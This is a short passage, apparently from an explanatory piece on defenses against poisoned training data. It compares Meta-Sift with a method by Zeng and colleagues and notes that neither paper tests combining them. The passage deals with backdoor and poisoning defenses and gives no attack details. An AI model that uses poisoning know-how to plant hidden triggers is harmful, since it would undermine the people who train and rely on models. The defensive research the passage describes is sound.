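The model also must not have trained on any of these examples, but Zeng and colleagues selected theirs from the training set. To combine the two methods, a defender would have to either apply Meta-Sift to a separate collection or retrain the model without the selected images. Neither paper tests this combination.
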